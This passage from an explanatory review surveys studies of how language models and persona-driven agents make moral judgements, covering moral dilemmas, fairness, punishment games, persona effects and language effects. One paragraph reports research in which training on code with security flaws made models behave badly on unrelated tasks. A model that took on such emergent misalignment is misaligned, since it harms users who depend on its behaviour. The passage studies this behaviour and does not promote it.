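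Models of equal size can also differ widely. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a distance of 0.8, but its same-sized successor, Llama 3.1, had a distance of 1.6. Three successive Gemma models with 2 billion parameters had distances of 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0. In the larger study, newer models were no closer to people after controlling for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear.

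### Moral foundations

Models also differ in which kinds of wrongdoing they treat as serious. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six developers to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one scene about fairness, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The human baseline came from a nationally representative sample of Americans who had rated the same scenes.

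On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. Models from the same developer tended to have similar patterns of ratings. Llama and Grok rated merely unconventional behaviour, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at least as severely as people did, while the other models rated it close to zero.

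Kirgis also found that, for nearly every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. The newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the furthest away, and those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer. The evidence is a plot that compresses the scores into two dimensions and includes only two to six models per developer. Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

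The trend seems to contradict the Moral Machine results, in which larger models were closer to people. But the Moral Machine comparison included very small models, some of which may have done the task poorly, whereas nearly all of Kirgis's were large commercial models. The human baselines also differ, because Kirgis used a sample of Americans and the Moral Machine data come from an international website. Both trends could be real if models' judgements become more human-like as the models get better at handling moral questions, and then move away from the average person's as developers train them towards particular values. GPT-4o was further from people than GPT-4, which fits that explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

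Models that rank moral principles similarly can still make different decisions. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and four other models to rank five moral foundations. All eight put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last. When asked whether to push a person off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people, six models said no, Gemini said yes and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose. In a game where they divided $100 with a player who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, the models offered between $25 and $57. The study did not measure how much each model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the smaller differences between offers may be due to chance.

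Averaging can hide differences too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok pairs of moral violations and asked which in each pair was worse. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. If it doesn't, no ranking of values can account for its choices.

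The test used seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. Only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million (2²¹) possible patterns of choices fit a ranking, so coin tosses would fit one about once in 416 attempts. The principles GPT-5.2 chose more often in each pair fitted a ranking in 10 of 12 sets of scenes, and DeepSeek's did in nine. Wasson and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which a model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. GPT-5.2 passed in six sets and DeepSeek in none. Two models can therefore have similar rankings but differ greatly in how reliably they follow them.

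After averaging all 12 sets, Wasson and colleagues found the same ranking for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and nearly the same one for DeepSeek and Grok. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that the models shared a stable set of priorities. All five models ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply when they reason before answering.

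### Punishing an unfair split

In a third-party punishment game, an observer can pay to punish someone who has treated another person unfairly. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults play this game, along with 1,017 agents on each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All four models were given the same set of personas, each with the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

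In each round, one player divided 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's points to zero. The 60 rounds covered every combination of the six splits and ten amounts.

People punished more as the split became less fair and less as the price rose. Agents on all four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishment, meaning the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing, were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. In a round where a person was 50% likely to punish, these ratios would make o3-mini about 92% likely to punish and DeepSeek-R1 about 98% likely.

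The agents also distinguished between fair and unfair splits more sharply than people did. Punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high as the split grew more unequal. The agents were less sensitive than people to the price of punishing, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. Paying that price was not a real loss for an agent, but the human participants lost very little too, since they received only 0.01 yuan per point.

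The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, were closer to people in how their decisions depended on price and reported emotion. By the measure Liu and colleagues used, price had about twice as much influence on DeepSeek-R1 as on DeepSeek-V3, though still less than on people. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is harder to interpret because o3-mini is both a reasoning model and a year newer than the version of GPT-3.5 in the study.

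A similar experiment found even larger differences between models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, ran 104 agents on each of five models and compared them with 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished most often and largely ignored the price, while Qwen-2.5, with 7 billion parameters, rarely punished. Both models come from Chinese developers, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 is nearly 100 times larger than Qwen-2.5, but size does not fully explain it either, because the similarly small Llama 3 also punished often.

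In this experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average. Liu and colleagues found GPT-3.5 far more punitive than people in almost the same game, so a model that seems human-like in one version of a game may not be in another. The two studies used different personas, prompts and human participants, and any of these could explain the different results.

### Judging who deserves help

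In the punishment games, agents decided how to treat someone who had been unfair. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, instead asked 21 models to label a person "good" or "bad" for helping someone or refusing to help. The models were given 43,200 short descriptions, in each of which the person in need had a good or bad reputation.

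When the person in need had a good reputation, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. They disagreed when the person had a bad reputation. Research on cooperation distinguishes four norms for these cases, and the table lists models whose judgements came close to each norm.

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Models close to it | Simulated cooperation |
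|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, both mixed with image scoring | 24% |

The percentages are for the pure norms, which individual models follow only approximately. They come from a simulation by Pires and colleagues in which 100 people meet in pairs, and one can give up some of their payoff to give the other five times as much. Some always help, some never do, and some help only people with good reputations. People tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. The norm determines each person's reputation, and everyone agrees on it. Under shunning, anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whatever they do. Bad reputations therefore spread, and people who help only those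 with good reputations find fewer people to help. Under stern judging, people can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation and keep their own good one.

The ranking changes when people form their own opinions instead of sharing one public record. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm then falls almost to zero. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the person in need will disagree about the helper too, so disagreements multiply. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm depends little on the reputation of the person in need, and cooperation stays at a moderate level.

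GPT-4o's judgements were close to the simple standing norm, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good person, which was enough to keep simulated cooperation low. These results depend on the strong assumption that everyone consults the same model and accepts its opinion, so they are not a forecast of how people would behave.

### Dividing goods

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods fairly between people who valued them differently. In one example, person A values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person B values them at 35, 40 and 25.

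| Aim | A receives | B receives | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 | 35 |
| Highest total | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Best result for the worse-off person | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 |

Dividing equally here means throwing away the second good, which leaves both people with less than either alternative would. People often accept such a loss. In a problem with only one perfectly equal division, 32.6% of human answers gave that division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. In another problem, a small sum of money could even out the shares. The equal division made up 55.1% of human answers, 8% of GPT-4o's, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

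GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the equal division far more often when they could pick from a list of possible divisions. GPT-4o chose it more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. Hosseini and Khanna found that when models built their own answers, they often gave each good to someone who valued it highly, and that they made errors of logic. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have favoured equality but failed to find the equal division. A researcher who used only the version without a list could mistake a failure of calculation for a moral preference.

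Later work suggests that models still judge fairness differently from people. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) asked models to judge divisions instead of producing them. Most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, were more likely than people to call a division fair if it was envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. They were less likely than people to accept divisions that met only weaker standards. Exceptions included DeepSeek-70B, which accepted two of the weaker standards about as often as people did.

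### What causes the differences

Of the possible causes, reasoning is the easiest to test, because researchers can often turn it on and off in the same model. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models that had to keep their explanations short allocated resources more efficiently and less equally. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when the model could write only one sentence. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covered newer models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, the measured biases were generally closer to zero at high reasoning settings than with reasoning off.

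Reasoning made models more like people in the Moral Machine dilemmas, mainly when the models were small, but it does not always do so. The coefficients in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* imply that reasoning reduces the distance from people by about 30% at 1 billion parameters, 9% at 100 billion and almost nothing at 1,000 billion. In *Fair Like Us?*, by contrast, reasoning models were among those that differed most from people over envy-free divisions.

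Testing the effect of post-training requires the same model before and after it, but developers of commercial models rarely release both versions. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used OLMo-3, an open model with both versions available. Part of post-training made the model slightly more likely to choose the option that benefited it, even when nothing was at stake (a shift of 0.011). Adding an incentive affected the model's choices both before and after post-training. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version can only continue a text, and that format can give misleading results for a model trained to chat.

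Researchers mostly have to infer how the training text affects a model's judgements. Companies do not publish enough about their data for outsiders to compare it, and similar profiles among one developer's models could come from shared text, shared post-training or both. Neuman and colleagues suggest that models learn philosophical ideas in pre-training and a cautious manner in post-training, but they say that their study cannot separate the two. A proper test would train copies of one model on different texts, then give them all the same post-training.

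Refusals can make models' values appear to differ. Suppose a model would condemn an action in 80 of 100 runs and accept it in the other 20, but refuses to answer in 40 of the runs where it would have condemned it. The remaining answers are 40 condemnations and 20 acceptances, so the recorded rate of condemnation falls from 80% to 67%. Reporting refusals separately, as Neuman and colleagues did for Mistral, lets readers see when this might have happened.

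The evidence on size is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, and for proprietary models the sizes are estimates. For version updates, researchers have directly observed the answers change, as with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but they don't know which part of the update was responsible. Neuman and colleagues warn that a company can also change the instructions or refusal rules of a product without renaming it. The punishment and cooperation studies all used models from 2025 or earlier, so anyone relying on their findings for a newer model would need to rerun the tests on it.

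## What the persona description changes and what it leaves fixed

Changing the persona can shift the answers substantially even when the model, language and questions stay the same. Costa and colleagues reported average ratings across their 15 models, on a scale from 0 to 5, for three personas that produced especially large shifts. The personas are a traditionalist who believes that people should celebrate Christmas only in December, a hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, and a statistician who worries about misreading the results of a data-analysis technique.

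| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Christmas traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Galatasaray fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

An opinion about Christmas was enough to more than double the purity rating. Fairness moved much less, by 0.9 points at most.

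### Robustness and susceptibility

To measure such effects over all 100 personas, Costa and colleagues start from two quantities for each persona p and item q. The mean μ(p, q) is the agent's average rating when it answers the item repeatedly, and the standard deviation σ(p, q), the square root of the variance, shows how much those repeated ratings scatter. With P personas and Q items, robustness (R) is the inverse of the average scatter:

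σ̄ = [sum of σ(p, q) over all personas and items] / (P × Q)

R = 1 / σ̄

Susceptibility (S) measures how far apart the personas are. For each item, τ(q) is the standard deviation of the personas' means around their overall mean μ̄(q), and S is the average of τ(q) over the items:

τ(q) = √{[sum of (μ(p, q) − μ̄(q))² over all personas] / P}

S = [τ(1) + τ(2) + … + τ(Q)] / Q

Suppose there are only two personas, the traditionalist and the statistician, and two items, one about justice and one about whether children should learn respect for authority. The ratings are invented.

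| Persona | Justice item | Authority item |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalist | Always 4 (mean 4, σ = 0) | 4 or 5 equally often (mean 4.5, σ = 0.5) |
| Statistician | 3 or 4 equally often (mean 3.5, σ = 0.5) | Always 1 (mean 1, σ = 0) |

The average scatter is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, so R = 1 / 0.25 = 4. With two personas, τ is half the gap between their means, which gives 0.25 for the justice item and 1.75 for the authority item. S is the average of these two values, 1.0, which doesn't show that the personas nearly agree about justice and strongly disagree about authority.

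The table lists ten of the fifteen models that Costa and colleagues tested, all at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Average scatter (σ̄) | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.009 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.011 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.036 | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.069 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.078 | 12.9 | 0.66 |
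| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.100 | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.103 | 9.8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.218 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.302 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.306 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

Robustness differs about 33-fold between the top and bottom of the table. If nine of an agent's ten ratings agree and the tenth is one point away, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3 has as much scatter as if almost every combination of persona and item had one such stray rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has as much as if about three combinations in 100 had one stray rating and the rest had none.

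Susceptibility varies much less, with the highest value only 1.6 times the lowest. The two measures are unrelated across the 15 models (a correlation of −0.03), so a model that repeats its answers exactly may still give very different answers for different personas. Even for the noisiest models, the average scatter was less than half the average spread between personas.

The 33-fold figure depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose two models waver between a 3 and a 4, and the logits of the two answers differ by 0.5 in one model and by 1 in the other. At a temperature of 1, their standard deviations are similar, at 0.48 and 0.44. At 0.1 they are 0.082 and 0.007, so the second model appears 12 times as robust as the first. Costa and colleagues also found that the robustness scores of five OpenAI models moved further apart as the temperature fell, although their order did not change. The ranking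 is therefore more informative than the ratios, and differences between models run at a temperature of 1 are likely to be smaller than those in the table.

### Pre-training or post-training

Costa and colleagues infer from how the scores group by developer that post-training mainly determines robustness and pre-training mainly determines susceptibility. Differences between six model families accounted for 96.3% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness (eta squared = 0.963). Randomly reshuffling the family labels produced such a strong grouping less than once in 50,000 times. They found no consistent effect of model size. They reason that post-training methods probably explain the differences, since each developer has its own. They suggest that Anthropic's practice of having a model criticise its own answers against written principles might explain why the Claude models scored highest.

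The effect on susceptibility was not statistically significant (eta squared = 0.539, p = 0.137). Costa and colleagues attribute the similar scores to training text that all developers share, which would teach every model roughly the same associations between kinds of people and moral views.

This reasoning has gaps. Models in one family often share training text, design and software as well as post-training, and any of these might affect how consistently they answer. The susceptibility result is also weak evidence that family makes no difference. Randomly grouping 15 models into six families would give an average eta squared of 5/14, or 0.36. The observed 0.539 is higher, but five of the six families contain only two models, which is too few to settle whether family matters. Post-training could also produce similar susceptibility scores across families if all developers post-train their models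 towards similar goals.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) later tested what training can change. Costa and Vicente trained one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training makes models behave badly on unrelated tasks too. They trained another copy of each model on secure code as a control, then gave every version the same 100 personas and 30 items.

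Susceptibility rose by 70% on average in the copies trained on flawed code. That is more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the 15 models in the earlier study, so pre-training does not permanently determine susceptibility. Robustness fell by 75% in those copies and by 60% in the controls, which were trained on secure code. These falls support the idea that later training affects robustness. The fall in the controls also suggests that robustness reflects something more general than moral training, because secure code has no obvious moral content.

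Both realistic and exaggerated personas can produce a high susceptibility score, so the rise after the training does not mean that the models played their characters better. GPT-4o's share of answers that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, which Costa and Vicente interpret as a loss of nuance. Such extreme answers can widen the spread between personas. Two personas with averages of 2 and 3 have a spread of 0.5, but if one answers 0 and the other 5, the spread is 2.5.

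*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the role of pre-training. The researchers studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developer released saved versions from throughout its training. They compared the model's internal activity when it wrote as, for example, an evil person and as a harmless one. The difference is called a "persona vector", and adding it to the model's activity while it writes makes the text more evil. They could extract such a vector after only 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early versions still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training mostly weakened some of the traits rather than creating new ones.

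So a model seems to learn to represent character traits early in pre-training, as Costa and colleagues' explanation requires. But the study covered only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), none of which is a moral outlook like a traditionalist's, and it used one fairly small model, with a partial replication on another. A better test would measure the same model's robustness and susceptibility before and after ordinary post-training, which OLMo-3 would make possible.

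### Value inertia

Other researchers have emphasised how little personas change models' answers. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and Cho gave seven models 200 randomly generated personas for each of two questionnaires, one of them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024 or earlier. For a typical item, about 60% of the answers were the same option out of six. Lee and colleagues call this tendency value inertia.

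Their inertia index for a moral foundation is

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread over the six options. The index is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if all six options are equally common. An even split between two options gives an entropy of 1 and an index of 1 − 1/2.585, or 0.61.

Care and fairness had by far the highest inertia in all seven models. Figures from Costa and colleagues show a similar pattern in 15 newer models, in all of which the personas' fairness ratings were closer together than their ratings for loyalty, authority or purity. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reproduces survey data in which 1,282 Norwegians also differed least on care and fairness.

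The table puts the three sets of results together. The fourth column gives a newly calculated average of the susceptibility scores of the 15 models in Costa and colleagues' study. The last column gives the standard deviation of the Norwegians' total scores on six items.

| Foundation | Inertia index | Answers on the two commonest options | Spread between personas | Spread between Norwegians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
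| Fairness | 0.50 | 90.6% | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| Care | 0.46 | 88.5% | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 66.0% | 0.86 | 4.5 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 68.1% | 0.89 | 4.6 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 61.9% | 0.98 | 5.0 |

Among both personas and people, ratings vary least for fairness and most for purity, with the same order in between. The questionnaire may therefore explain some of the stability in fairness ratings, since hardly anyone objects to fairness when asked about it in general terms. The spread for purity is 1.8 times the spread for fairness between personas, and 1.3 times between Norwegians. This comparison is rough because the two columns use different calculations. The top of the scale also limits a persona's effect. The models in Costa and colleagues' study already rated fairness at 4.4 out of 5 without a persona, which left much less room to raise the rating than to lower it.

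Lee and colleagues also repeated their survey with three separate sets of 200 personas, and the results correlated at about 0.99. They conclude that the pattern comes from the models and not from the choice of personas. The high correlations show that the averages are reliable, but individual personas could still have a large effect. Two large random samples of people from the same population would also give nearly identical averages, however much the people in each sample disagreed.

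A breakdown of three models' answers to the second questionnaire, which measures personal values, gives better evidence on individual differences. The persona's religion had a large effect on how much an agent valued tradition (Cohen's d = 1.42, meaning the gap between groups was 1.42 times the typical variation within them). Average scores ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, or concern for the welfare of all people (d = 0.32). The persona's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues caution that the models may have reproduced a stereotype of Orthodox Christians as traditional.

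Lee and colleagues think it is good that a persona cannot easily override an assistant's aversion to harm. They find the same resistance harder to justify for views on authority and tradition, on which human populations differ more.

### Political personas in the Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine dilemmas, by contrast, giving a model opposite personas sometimes changed its judgements more than the corresponding groups of people differ in theirs. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested three now-old models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, on 10,000 dilemmas. They gave the models seven pairs of opposite personas, such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person", and compared each pair with human respondents from the same two groups.

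The Moral Decision Distance is the straight-line distance between the nine AMCEs of one persona and those of its opposite. For GPT-4o, the distance between the conservative and progressive personas was 0.48. If the whole difference lay in one characteristic, how often the car spares a group would shift by 24 percentage points. If it were spread evenly over all nine, the shift would be 8 points for each.

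Among people, age and gender affected these choices the most, and politics made little difference. In all three models, the persona's politics had an especially strong effect. Much of GPT-4o's shift concerned social status. The conservative persona favoured saving people of high status, as GPT-4o did without a persona, but the progressive persona favoured people of low status. No human group reversed a preference in this way.

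The progressive persona also made GPT-4o less like actual progressives. Its distance from progressive respondents was 1.16, whereas GPT-4o without a persona was 0.85 from respondents as a whole. On GPT-3.5, however, 13 of the 14 personas were closer to their human group than the model without a persona was to respondents as a whole.

### Why both findings can hold

Inertia and exaggerated political differences are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues found less variety than they expected from 200 different characters, but they did not compare it with the variety among 200 people. Kim and colleagues compared personas with people and found that one label had too much effect. A model's answers could easily vary too little between personas on one question and too much on another.

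The personas also differed. Lee and colleagues assembled theirs from randomly chosen attributes. One was a 33-year-old divorced Black Muslim man from Macao who lived in Italy, owned or managed a farm, and had the highest income level but only an early-childhood education. The description doesn't include political views, the attribute that changed GPT-4o's Moral Machine judgements most. Little in this description suggests that the man would have an unusual opinion about fairness, whereas the word "progressive" summarises a person's opinions.

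Personas that state moral priorities can have a large effect. Andersen and Dichas gave one persona the values of care and fairness and another the values of loyalty, authority and purity, with all the text in Norwegian. They measured how much higher each set of values scored under its own persona than under the opposite one, then added the two differences, for a maximum of 60 points. The total was 32.6 for Gemma 4 E4B, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B.

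The scores of two other models, NorMistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, changed by less than 2 points. Both models had also failed the questionnaire's attention check, which suggests that their answers did not depend properly on the question, so their stability is not evidence of firm values. Andersen and Dichas also found that a persona could make a model start passing the attention check. A change in that model's scores may then show that it has begun to respond to the questions rather than that its values have shifted.

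A persona's label also has to be relevant to the question to affect the answer. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), da Silva, Minetto and colleagues had agents running on Qwen3-VL 8B rate photographs of city scenes on a scale from negative to positive. The personas varied in gender, income, politics and personality. Politics had a negligible effect and gender had no measurable effect. The task was not a moral one, and a progressive and a conservative may well feel the same about a photograph of a street. But the personas did make the ratings more extreme. Agents with personas chose one of the two most extreme labels 77.8% of the time, compared with about 65% for the same model without a persona and 35.3% for people.

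### Labels, names and interviews

The same persona can be described in different ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed prompts from 47 earlier papers and sorted them by how they assign the role and how they convey the persona's background.

| Choice | Version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" |
| Role | Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" |
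| Role | Interview | The prompt contains an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender |
| Background | Explicit label | "a Hispanic woman" |
| Background | Structured label | "a person of gender 'female'" |
| Background | Name | "Ms. Garcia" |

Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. One task used 100 questions from US opinion polls and measured the distance between the models' answers and those of the corresponding group of people. Random answers would have scored 0.25. On OLMo 2 7B, the model that did best, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt used labels, but the format made no difference when it used names.

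Changing the foundation model had a larger effect than changing the format. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers. Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single answer in 88% of cases, so it could not match a group whose members disagree, though it was good at identifying the majority's opinion.

The wording of the persona mattered more when the agents described themselves freely. Explicit labels led to more stereotyped descriptions, such as Black personas who emphasised their strength and resilience. Some models also switched to another language when playing Hispanic personas, although the whole prompt was in English. Names and interviews reduced both problems. But names can also mislead a model. Some surnames common among Black Americans produced characters who lived in France.

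These were not moral questionnaires, so the size of the effect on normative judgements is unknown. Still, agent surveys often use a direct role with an explicit label, as Deck and colleagues did when they told agents to behave like college students. A researcher could check how much the label affects the result by rerunning part of the survey in the interview format.

### Blame in everyday disputes

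Personas can also affect what happens when agents argue. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 131 relationship disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It includes only cases on which human judges had split evenly. Agents rated each one from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are strongly to blame), so the human average was 3. Each of the 500 personas combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality.

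On GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas had an average score below 3, meaning that they blamed the narrator more than the other people in the story. The persona mostly changed how much the agents blamed the narrator. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most, while social class made no significant difference. Agents on Qwen3-235B more often blamed the other people, so changing the model could reverse the overall judgement.

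Adding a persona shifted the average judgement, and the direction depended on the model. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona, higher than with any group of personas, so adding one made it blame the narrator more. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the narrator less when given a persona.

Liu and colleagues then paired agents that disagreed and had them argue until their ratings matched, for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and so did personas high in openness or agreeableness. The personas that agreed most often also tended to be easier to persuade, so their high rate of agreement does not show that their arguments were better.

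The models assigned a higher probability to their chosen rating at the end of a debate than at the start, whether or not that rating had changed. An agent's apparent confidence after a discussion is therefore a poor sign that the discussion improved its judgement. Reversing the order of the speakers did not significantly change their confidence or how often they agreed, but the test used pairs of agents, and the result may not apply to the larger groups that Deck and colleagues used.

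## What changes when the question is asked in another language

Changing the language of a prompt can change a model's judgement even without a persona. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked whether this explanation was reasonable, one model answered yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but no in Arabic, and its Hindi reply contained no readable verdict. The reason it gave in Arabic was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing. That sounds more like a reason to stop than an objection to stopping, so the model may have misunderstood the question rather than applied a different moral standard.

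Researchers usually translate the whole prompt, so, like Deck and colleagues, they can show that language matters but not which part of the prompt changed the judgements.

### The first multilingual tests

*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B on four dilemmas in seven languages, each with a principle to apply. For example, one principle put loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and another put impartiality first. GPT-4 reached the verdict the principle required in 93.3% of cases in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi. Every principle had an opposite, so a model that ignored the principles and always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. Agarwal et al. could not tell whether the differences reflected the cultures behind the languages or poor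 performance in some of the languages.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated Moral Machine dilemmas into 107 languages with Google Translate and tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. For most models, the distance between the model's preferences and human preferences did not correlate significantly with the number of people who speak the language. The maximum possible distance is 2.45, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Models' judgements are therefore not always furthest from people's in languages with few speakers, though the number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text in a language a model learned from.

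*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) ran the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 100 times per language on four models. Language affected the scores for every foundation, but the effect depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini rated the equality items higher in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese (3.1 out of 5 on average) than in English, French, Russian and Spanish (2.6). Llama 3.1 8B rated them lower in the first group of languages (2.2) than in the second (2.4). This difference suggests that the models were not simply reproducing the values of each language's speakers, which should have shifted both models' scores in the same direction.

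### English, Chinese and native judgements

A model might do best in the language in which people originally made the judgements. Farid and colleagues tested this on 13 downloadable models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. The current version of their study includes eight models from 2026 (four sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4) and older Llama, Mistral and OLMo models.

A translation program translated the English and Chinese benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, into the other five languages. The UniMoral benchmark needed no translation because speakers of each language supplied its cases and judgements.

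| Source of the cases and judgements | Benchmark | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| English | MoralExceptQA and five parts of ETHICS | English best on all six tests (0.72 to 0.93) |
| Chinese | CMoralEval | Russian best (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind |
| Each language separately | UniMoral | English 0.75, Spanish 0.63, Chinese 0.62, Russian 0.57, Arabic 0.47, Hindi 0.32 |

The scores are weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For a verdict such as "permissible", precision is the share of the model's "permissible" answers that match the human judgement. Recall is the share of the cases people called permissible that the model also called permissible. Then

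F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score averages the F1 scores for each verdict, weighted by how often people gave that verdict. If people called half the cases permissible, coin tosses would score about 0.5. A model that always answered "permissible" would score 0.33, because its F1 would be 0.67 for that verdict (precision 0.5, recall 1) and 0 for the other.

On the Chinese benchmark, the models did about as well as guessing even in their best language, so their slightly higher score in English than in Chinese is weak evidence about whose morality they had learned. The Hindi score of 0.32 on UniMoral is close to what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, and unreadable replies may have lowered it further. Neither problem would be a sign of a distinct moral outlook in Hindi.

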